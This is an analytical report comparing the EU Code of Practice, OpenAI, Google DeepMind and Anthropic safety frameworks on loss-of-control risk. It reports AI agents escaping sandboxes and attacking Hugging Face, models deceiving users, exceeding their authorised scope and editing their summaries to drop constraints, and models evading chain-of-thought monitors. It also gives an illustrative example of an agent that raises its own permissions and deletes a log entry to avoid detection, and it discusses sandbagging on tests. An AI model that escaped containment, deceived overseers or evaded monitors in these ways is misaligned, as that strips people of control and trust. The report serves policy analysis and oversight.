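| **Protection of the model's weights** | Level 3 on a security scale by the research institute RAND | Level 4 or higher on the same scale |

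The safeguards come in stages. Before development starts, the company puts the security in place and tells governments, outside researchers and the public what its models can do in AI research, including models it keeps for internal use. Before its own staff use the model, the company has to argue in a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration. A governance board and an outside organisation both have to approve the safety case. If AI research speeds up, the company monitors the pace and, if necessary, tries to coordinate a less extreme pace with others. The only requirement for release is that the company monitors how customers use the model for AI research. Most of the safeguards apply inside the company, where this danger would begin.

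The other tier, for sabotage, covers models that could undermine their developer's security, safety research or monitoring, or plant hidden goals in their successors. In August METR gave no numerical threshold for this tier, but by November it had added a list of signs, any one of which would place a model in it. One is completing software tasks that take experts more than eight hours, with 80% reliability. Another is evidence that the model hides information in its written reasoning. The safeguards include automated monitoring of that reasoning, minimal permissions for AI agents, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

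METR says it wrote the sample to fit the legal requirements, not as its own recommendation, and that it does not believe the sample reduces risk to an acceptable level. The sample is still more concrete than anything in the Code, which sets conditions for a valid tier but gives no example of one.

### Signatures and enforcement

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter that summer, which covers loss of control, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

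The legal duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can require documents from a developer and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual sales and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

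The Commission first used these powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information. One covered safety and security, independent evaluation, and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. The Commission contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, among others.

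In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about actual losses of control, in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. Euronews first reported this on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed over whether the Act covered these incidents, since the agents had been in testing.

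Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer, which is as good an answer as there is so far. In the Italian site's rendering, the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This lets the Commission act on the worst cases, but only after containment has failed, whereas the Code asks signatories to manage the risk throughout development. A developer whose sandbox is badly built but has not yet leaked would face little risk of enforcement.

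By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the proceedings to open that month or in January. They said that the Act exempts research but that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet established that either company broke the law.

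### Could a developer set its tiers too high?

A company that writes its own tiers can set them too high to ever constrain it. The Code even gives it a reason to do so, since there must always be one tier that the model has not reached. Suppose a developer's only tier for loss of control is a model that can take over a data centre and hold it for a week. That tier is measurable, and perhaps no current model has reached it, but a great deal could go wrong below that level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that companies were publishing and updating their safety frameworks but that these had "weak teeth". The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for much stricter rules, but the incentive it points to is real.

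METR's revision shows how easily this could happen, even without bad intentions. A model that could complete 20-hour research projects would have reached the August tier but could fall below the November one. METR moved its only tier for AI research, whereas for cyberattacks it kept the 8-hour tier and added a stricter one at 40 hours. The tighter security and the new signs of sabotage partly offset this. METR also had no product to sell, so a company that made the same change just before a launch would deserve more suspicion.

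The Code's main protection against this is outside scrutiny. Independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to tests by the company's own staff. These evaluators must not depend financially on the company, and they need adequate time and access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the company searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is a concern for loss of control, because few people can test for it well.

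Even good evaluators solve only part of the problem. They can show that a model completes 32-hour projects when its developer claimed a limit of 15 hours, but the Code does not require them to decide whether the tier should have been set at 40 hours.

The developer and the AI Office must decide that question. The developer must justify its tiers and give the Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it. It must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are unacceptable. It must also record what changed in each update and why, so the Office can see if a company raises a tier. The public gets less information, since companies need publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

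The Code separates a company's risk-monitoring executive from those who run research and products, although a company may propose a different arrangement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, offers a detailed checklist for dividing these roles. The separation should make it harder for the head of a product to raise a tier that blocks it, but the risk executive and the product head still work for the same company.

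So much depends on whether the AI Office can and will reject a tier. The drafters wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. More than a year later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies write the tiers, since they know their models best and the field moves quickly. METR changed its number after three months, while the drafters suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, so a fixed threshold in the Code might have been out of date before anyone enforced it. But the AI Office could publish a limit on how high companies can set the first loss-of-control tier and revise it as models improve, because the drafters wrote that the chapter should be read in accordance with any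 guidance from the Office. The guidance that Virkkunen described in October, which the Commission sent out with its requests, was about how to carry out external evaluations.

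## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades the most dangerous abilities of its models on two levels, High and Critical, in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Loss of control has no level of its own, although it is one of the reasons self-improvement has a Critical level. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, has three tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls most of that scale exploratory.

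### The version in force

OpenAI published the first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework*, is dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI was still using Version 2 when it rated its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. *Path to Astra*, the post that announced the rating, links to the April 2025 update.

By then OpenAI had already decided that version 2 was not enough. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, the company said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. It has since announced changes piece by piece. A post of 28 September gave guidelines for training runs and mentioned that a framework to codify them was in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes how the company now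 reviews models at each stage. The September and November posts describe changing practice and are not a version 3 of the framework.

OpenAI covers loss of control by name in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, before the promised rewrite. The document explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian law and the European Code of Practice. When it announced the document, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

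The two documents have very different harm thresholds. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would count under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall well short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

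### What High and Critical trigger

A High ability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical ability creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". The table shortens the definitions from version 2.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
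| **Cybersecurity** | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
| **AI self-improvement** | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Improves itself recursively, through fully automated AI research |

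OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must protect the model with stronger security during development. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Version 2 does not contain that standard. It has a long appendix of safeguards that might satisfy the High level, but no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. The length of a halt therefore depends on how soon OpenAI writes a standard and how demanding that standard is.

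The company also decides whether a model has reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. This exception makes some sense for weapons, because withholding help achieves less when people can get it elsewhere. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's badly controlled model does not make OpenAI's own model easier to control.

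### Critical self-improvement in detail

Within the Preparedness Framework, the Critical level for self-improvement comes closest to superintelligence. A model reaches it if it meets either of two indicators:

- **Leading indicator:** the model is a superhuman research-scientist agent.
- **Lagging indicator:** the model causes a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace is sustainable for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, and its example of the faster pace is four weeks.

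OpenAI is concerned that new abilities and risks would emerge faster than its staff could identify and mitigate them, until people could no longer be sure of controlling the system. A superhuman research scientist would outperform people in one profession, whereas superintelligence would do so in essentially all of them. A model should therefore reach the Critical level before superintelligence, which makes the level useful as a warning.

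The lagging indicator is measurable, but it would be met late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would by then have made about as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace, or three generations of models at four weeks each. Someone would also have to separate the model's contribution from the effect of hiring more researchers or buying more chips.

The leading indicator should come earlier, but version 2 doesn't list tasks or set a score that would show when an agent had become superhuman. METR's sample tier for automated AI research, set at projects that take an expert 40 hours, is cruder but much easier to test.

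Another weakness is that the High level for self-improvement requires stronger security but not safeguards against misalignment, even though a model that does much of OpenAI's research would be well placed to sabotage it. Models that reach High in cybersecurity do need those safeguards before large-scale internal use. OpenAI treats the High level for self-improvement mainly as a signal that it needs to make progress on safety research and security before a model reaches Critical.

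The framework has no level for AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's announcement of 3 September, but the framework called for extra safeguards because of Astra's cybersecurity rating. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The proposal was an appeal to other developers, and version 2 of the framework has no such limit.

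### Abilities tracked without thresholds

OpenAI calls the three categories with High and Critical levels "Tracked Categories". To qualify, an ability must pose a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with existing tools, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI puts abilities that do not yet meet these criteria into "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical levels.

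Most of the abilities associated with loss of control are in the research group:

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Sandbagging:** performing differently in safety tests than in real conditions, so that the tests are no longer valid.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
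- **Undermining safeguards:** deceiving overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it, or sabotaging its safeguards.

The fifth research category covers nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's former Model Autonomy category included long-range autonomy, replication and self-improvement. In version 2, OpenAI gave self-improvement a category with levels and moved the other two to the research group because it did not think their threat models were mature enough. That is a reasonable argument about measurement, but the move means that OpenAI set no limit in advance for a model that copies itself and resists being switched off.

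Findings in the research categories can still affect what the framework requires. For example, if testers find that a model can undermine safeguards, and the model is High or Critical in a tracked category, the case for its safeguards must show that they work despite that ability. This requirement applies only to models at those levels. If a model can replicate itself but has not reached either level in any tracked category, the listed response is to make replication a tracked category.

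Even when OpenAI has to guard against a misaligned model, it can argue that the model is safe because the model cannot act autonomously, has good values or follows instructions. It can also argue that monitors would catch the model or that the system's design would contain it. OpenAI needs at least one of these arguments for each plausible route to harm. An attempt to escape a container is evidence against the claim that a model follows instructions, but OpenAI could still rely on the container. After its agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

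OpenAI has now observed behaviour that falls under some of its research categories. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased model that altered the summaries it used to continue its work, to "disregard its normal constraints". OpenAI found 27 instances of this. It warned that the incidents did not show how often its models misbehave, but they do weaken the case for treating undermining safeguards as a subject for research only.

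### The three loss-of-control tiers

The Preparedness Framework still separates tracked categories from research categories, but the Frontier Governance Framework partly avoids this split. It defines loss of control in nearly the same way as the European Code, and grades models by their autonomy, ability to deceive and potential for unauthorised action.

A Tier 1 model completes multi-step tasks below expert level and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people or systems monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading human control. Tier 3 is closer to superintelligence than anything in the Preparedness Framework.

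Each tier combines skill at work with skill at deception, so some models won't fit neatly into any tier. A model that was mediocre at programming but excellent at hiding its behaviour would be below Tier 2 on one measure and above it on the other. Tier 3 is also hard to identify, because the usual evidence comes from the monitoring that such a model can evade. Testers can partly get around this by instructing a model to evade the monitors and seeing whether it succeeds.

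The consequences are also weaker than at the Critical level. The tiers have no safeguards of their own, and reaching Tier 3 does not automatically halt development. OpenAI instead applies a general rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The document applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI also warns that, apart from self-improvement, the tiers "may evolve substantially".

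### Tiers and judgement in 2026

OpenAI stopped or restricted work on its models several times between July and September 2026. The framework's levels account for only some of these decisions.

| Decision | Main cause | Role of the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in internal access to a long-running model, reported on 20 July | Failures that existing tests had not captured | None reported |
| Two-week pause in some frontier training, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating | Partial |
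| Tighter controls on Astra and limited access to its cyber abilities, from August | Astra's possible, then confirmed, Critical rating | Decisive |
| Halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models, ending on 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | None reported |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced in late September | Deception and a tendency to exceed its authorised scope | None reported |

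The clearest example of the framework working is OpenAI's response to Astra's cyber abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out a Critical rating in August and paused any work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. From 7 August, it used software tools to monitor every use of Astra. For other models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, it required this monitoring only in evaluations with tools and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

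On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. The company initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers, and released the model two days later.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule to halt development. It continued the Astra work that met its new security requirements and paused the rest. That complies with version 2 if the new requirements amount to a Critical standard, which OpenAI evidently thought they did. But OpenAI developed the requirements after it suspected that Astra was Critical, so it lost much of the protection of setting a limit in advance. Some experts thought the models behind the July break-in might have reached the point where the rule required a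 halt (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI says Astra was the first Critical model and had no part in the break-in.

Misalignment did influence how OpenAI treated Astra, as a possible cause of cyber harm. OpenAI required safeguards against criminals using the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date.

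*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had done. She said it also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even where that might be unsafe. The High and Critical levels measure abilities rather than tendencies like these, so a model can become less trustworthy from one version to the next while its level stays the same.

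On the public evidence, OpenAI shelved the model mainly because of its judgement about how the model behaved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The framework's levels could have led to the decision indirectly, because a model at the Critical level needs safeguards against misaligned actions, and those safeguards might no longer have been sufficient for a less obedient model.

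Judgement is clearly useful, since it caught problems that the levels missed, but it also failed at least once. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. It is also harder to hold a company to judgement than to the levels. If OpenAI's leaders had released GPT-6.1 Astra, an outsider would have had difficulty pointing to a level they had ignored.

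### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's level. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

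Under the guidelines 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone outside the team that wrote the case then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run.

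The guidelines also cover what happens after training starts. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company must have a plan to pause every affected run if it discovers something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious misalignment incident, it investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

This would fill some of the gaps in version 2. The September escape happened inside OpenAI, so a rule about deployment would have come too late. A safety case can also cover a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The individual vetoes are stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, at least if they bind the chief executive too. But all three reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model.

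thezvi considers the guidelines a big improvement on current practice but doubts that they would add up to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One objection is that a list of known risks can leave out the one that matters. Another is that an attempted escape should count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it or the model gives up. That seems right, since a blocked attempt is evidence about the model's tendencies, and the next attempt might succeed.

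By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before models moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also concluded that frontier training should take place without live internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed frontier training on 1 October under that restriction. Three weeks later, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

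## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind sorts dangerous abilities into two types of capability level. Critical Capability Levels cover abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Tracked Capability Levels, added in April 2026, cover abilities that could lead to significant but less severe harm. The ability to evade human control has only a tracked level. The critical levels closest to loss of control concern automated AI research.

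Google DeepMind published the first version of the framework in May 2024 and version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the latest of the four versions the company lists. In October 2026, the company applied that version's levels to the Gemini 4 Argon model.

### From early warning to safety case

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. To define a level, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities a model would need for one of them. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

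"Early warning evaluations" test how close a model is to a critical level. Because a model can improve between full assessments, the company sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. As an invented example, suppose a score of 80 on a test corresponds to the critical level, and models usually gain 10 points between assessments. An alert at 70 would be just early enough, and one at 65 would leave a margin in case a model improved faster than usual.

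When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff judge how near it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which is usually to add safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the test turned out to be too easy, but it also means the company can change its own threshold without asking anyone outside.

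A model that reaches a critical capability level needs security measures, which protect its weights from theft or tampering, and deployment measures, which limit what people can do with the model or what it can do by itself. Staff must also write a safety case, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before release. But the company requires only adequate security for further development, and no level triggers a halt like the one at OpenAI's Critical level.

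The security requirement also has an exception. Google DeepMind recommends a security level on the RAND scale for each critical ability, but it may accept a lower level if the model is protected at least as well as other models with similar abilities. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all stay below the recommended level.

### Why misalignment has its own rules

Misuse starts with a person, so Google DeepMind focuses on what outsiders can get from a released model. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, looks for ways around the refusals, and polices accounts. Its assessors may also consider whether another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, in which case the release would add little risk.

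Misalignment risk comes from the model itself and can begin inside the company. The safeguards include giving the model fewer tools and permissions, monitoring and auditing it, and training it to behave as intended. The list of factors for this risk does not include what rivals have released, which avoids one of the weaknesses in OpenAI's framework.

The internal body must also approve "high-risk internal deployments" of a model that has reached one of these levels, such as using it to build Google's security infrastructure or to automate AI research. Version 3.0 applied the rule to "large scale" internal deployments. The new wording covers a team of five that lets a model rewrite security software, which the old wording might not have covered.

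Google DeepMind promises a full capability assessment before a new model's first external release. If researchers start using the model months earlier, they may not yet know that it has reached a level that requires approval. The company runs other checks during development, so this timing gap may be small in practice, but its size depends on the company's discretion.

### The instrumental reasoning levels

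Google DeepMind's earlier scale for misalignment measured instrumental reasoning, which means working out what steps would help achieve a goal. Those steps can include avoiding detection. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had two levels of instrumental reasoning. Both depended on situational awareness, a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it is running in, and on stealth, its ability to get around basic oversight.

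Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a fault on a server. The agent shows situational awareness when it notices from the file names that the server is real rather than a test, and that a monitoring program copies the activity log every hour. It shows stealth when it gives itself extra permissions just after one copy and deletes the log entry before the next. A model reaches Level 1 when it is good enough at both that, without additional safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

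The suggested response to Level 1 was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. The plan on the server takes several steps, and if the agent has to write them down to get them right, a monitor can detect the plan before the agent carries it out. Google DeepMind proposed such monitoring for high-stakes internal uses.

At Level 2, the model is so capable that the company cannot detect or rule out such behaviour even while monitoring its outputs, including its written reasoning. The model might plan without writing anything down, or write an innocent explanation while doing something else. A monitor that only reads text would fail in both cases. Google DeepMind offered no safeguard for this level and listed it as "future work". It wrote that additional measures "may be warranted" once a model can reason effectively in ways that nobody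 can monitor.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind described both levels as illustrative and attached no release conditions to either, so a model could have reached Level 2 without triggering any binding requirement.

### One level kept, one dropped

In version 3.1, Level 1 became the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level, with almost the same definition. Once a model reaches this level, the company must now periodically assess the remaining risk of misalignment, including from internal use, and add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable.

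Google DeepMind did not replace Level 2 and does not explain why in its list of changes. Assessors still have to consider whether a model could get around its safeguards, but no level marks the point at which monitoring stops working. This is a loss, because the old Level 2 at least identified a situation for which the company had no solution.

The surviving level is also, oddly, only a tracked one. Tracked levels are for harm that is less than severe, but a model that could be "significantly undermining human control" sounds severely dangerous. The level requires no safety case and has no alert threshold or recommended security level. The company's aim of informing governments about dangerous models applies only to critical levels. A model that was mediocre at AI research could become extremely good at evading oversight without ever reaching a critical level for misalignment.

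*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls tracked levels an improvement but describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on internal judgement. The governance section is a single paragraph that names no committee or executive, so an outsider can't tell who decides that a model has reached a level or who could overrule that decision.

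### Automated AI research

Version 3.1 combines misalignment and AI research in one risk domain. The table compares its three levels.

| | Stealth and situational awareness | AI research acceleration, level 1 | AI research automation, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of level** | Tracked | Critical | Critical |
| **What places a model there** | The company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
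| **Recommended security** | None specified | Level 3 on the RAND scale | Level 4 on the RAND scale |
| **Safety case** | Not required | Required | Required |

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind linked AI research to human control partly because a model that can speed up AI research may also be better at undermining control, and its usefulness may tempt companies to deploy it more widely. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) adds that companies will probably build such models into AI development and deployment, where a misaligned one could interfere with its successors.

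The acceleration level is a late warning, like OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement, but OpenAI specifies a fivefold speed-up, while Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially". The automation level is easier to picture, but "any team" could mean a single team or every team, and a model might be able to replace one team long before it could replace them all.

To assess these levels, the company can use evidence from its own work as well as tests. It argues that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into automating AI research than Google does, so its own experience should show roughly what a model can do. The same argument would not work for biological weapons, since a determined attacker might get more out of a model than the testers did.

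For the automation level, Google DeepMind warns of "potentially superhuman AI systems wielded by threat actors". This is the closest the framework comes to discussing superintelligence, and it has no separate level for superintelligence or AGI. The warning is as much about who would control such systems as about whether anyone could. The company recommends the stronger security only as a standard for the whole field, arguing that one developer's precautions would achieve little if others did not match them.

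### What the company concluded about Gemini 4 Argon

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still presented misalignment as an exploratory addition to four main risk domains. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October 2026, has a chapter of about 30 pages on loss of control. The chapter covers the capability levels, the automation of Google's research, and the model's alignment, including whether it cheats on tasks or oversteps its instructions.

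Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the company "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. The company reached the same conclusion about the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information within the weapons domain. These conclusions are weaker than a finding that Argon has reached those levels, but the company added safeguards and has developed a platform for monitoring AI agents and responding to their actions.

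Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, which implies that Argon is below the acceleration level. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved. This is a reason to keep checking, because a company can automate a growing share of the steps while the slowest human step still limits the overall pace.

The monitoring results are more worrying. Argon's written reasoning is readable by default, but thezvi reports that the model can often evade monitoring of that reasoning when motivated to. Evading it makes the model perform worse on hard tasks, which is somewhat reassuring because complicated sabotage may require the model to reason openly. Simple sabotage, such as deleting one line of a log, might not require much reasoning. These results are directly relevant to the old Level 2, which the company had dropped six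 months earlier.

Google DeepMind avoids training Argon directly against its monitors so that the model's reasoning stays readable. A model rewarded for satisfying a monitor could learn to hide its plans instead of abandoning them. thezvi thinks monitoring is getting harder anyway, partly because models can do more without written reasoning.

He also found the report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough information to interpret them. Like other developers, including Anthropic in its risk reports, Google DeepMind increasingly relies on holistic assessments, in which staff run many tests and then form an overall judgement. thezvi thinks this can work at a company with a strong safety culture but is useless at one that only wants to look safe. Argon is no longer the latest model in its series; the programmer Simon Willison has described the launch of Gemini 4 Neon.

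### Should a framework grade ability or inclination?

The instrumental reasoning levels measure a model's ability, although Flynn and colleagues described them as warnings for when a model "starts to think deceptively", which sounds like an inclination. A model with no tendency to deceive can reach the tracked level if it would be good enough at evading oversight.

This choice is sensible because a model that can't evade oversight is fairly safe in this respect, whatever its inclinations. Testers can also measure the ability early, by instructing a model to get past a monitor. To measure inclination, they have to wait for the model to try by itself, which it may do only rarely. If a model attempts to evade oversight in one of every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, but over a million tasks the model would make about 100 attempts.

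The main objection to tests of stealth is that a capable model may recognise them and fail on purpose. This is a practical concern for Argon because thezvi reports that it is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models were. Google DeepMind examined deliberate underperformance in its tests for weapons risks.

Version 3.1 does not explicitly answer this objection, but parts of it help. Google DeepMind defines the tracked level by what it cannot rule out, so a low score should not be enough if testers suspect the model of holding back. The company also considers outside evaluations and incidents after release, and it gives models extra tools and computing power during tests to bring out their full ability. Regular testing also helps. A model needs some skill at stealth to hide that skill, so testers should see early signs of it unless the model's abilities jump between two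 assessments.

After a model reaches the tracked level, the company can accept the risk if its safeguards are strong enough or if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. The second option depends on the model's inclinations and is much harder to justify, because a model with good situational awareness can behave well whenever it suspects that someone is watching.

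thezvi quotes Argon warning itself against a "compiler hijack" because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon decided against the hijack, which is the right result, but its stated reason was that people would find out. That is weak evidence about what it would do if it expected to go unnoticed. A safer rule would require more safeguards when there is evidence of bad inclinations, without accepting evidence of good inclinations as a substitute for safeguards.

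## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a series of AI Safety Levels, with a promise to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of the levels with regular written arguments about risk and made its promise to delay depend on what competitors do. Two of the policy's current thresholds concern loss of control, and neither triggers an automatic halt. One is for misaligned AI in sensitive positions, and the other, which Anthropic has reportedly reached, is for automated AI research.

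### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, ASL-2 for the language models of 2023, and ASL-3 for the next level of more dangerous systems. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic's promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on".

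It was reasonable to wait to define the levels for much more capable models, since nobody knew in 2023 how to contain them. The commitment to pause was supposed to make even an undefined level a barrier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the levels implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

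The first version also had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability most obviously related to losing control of a model. Reaching it would have triggered stricter safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" in October 2024, so reaching it would only prompt more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first considered, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. In the same update it added a threshold for AI research, which it split in March 2025 into one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress.

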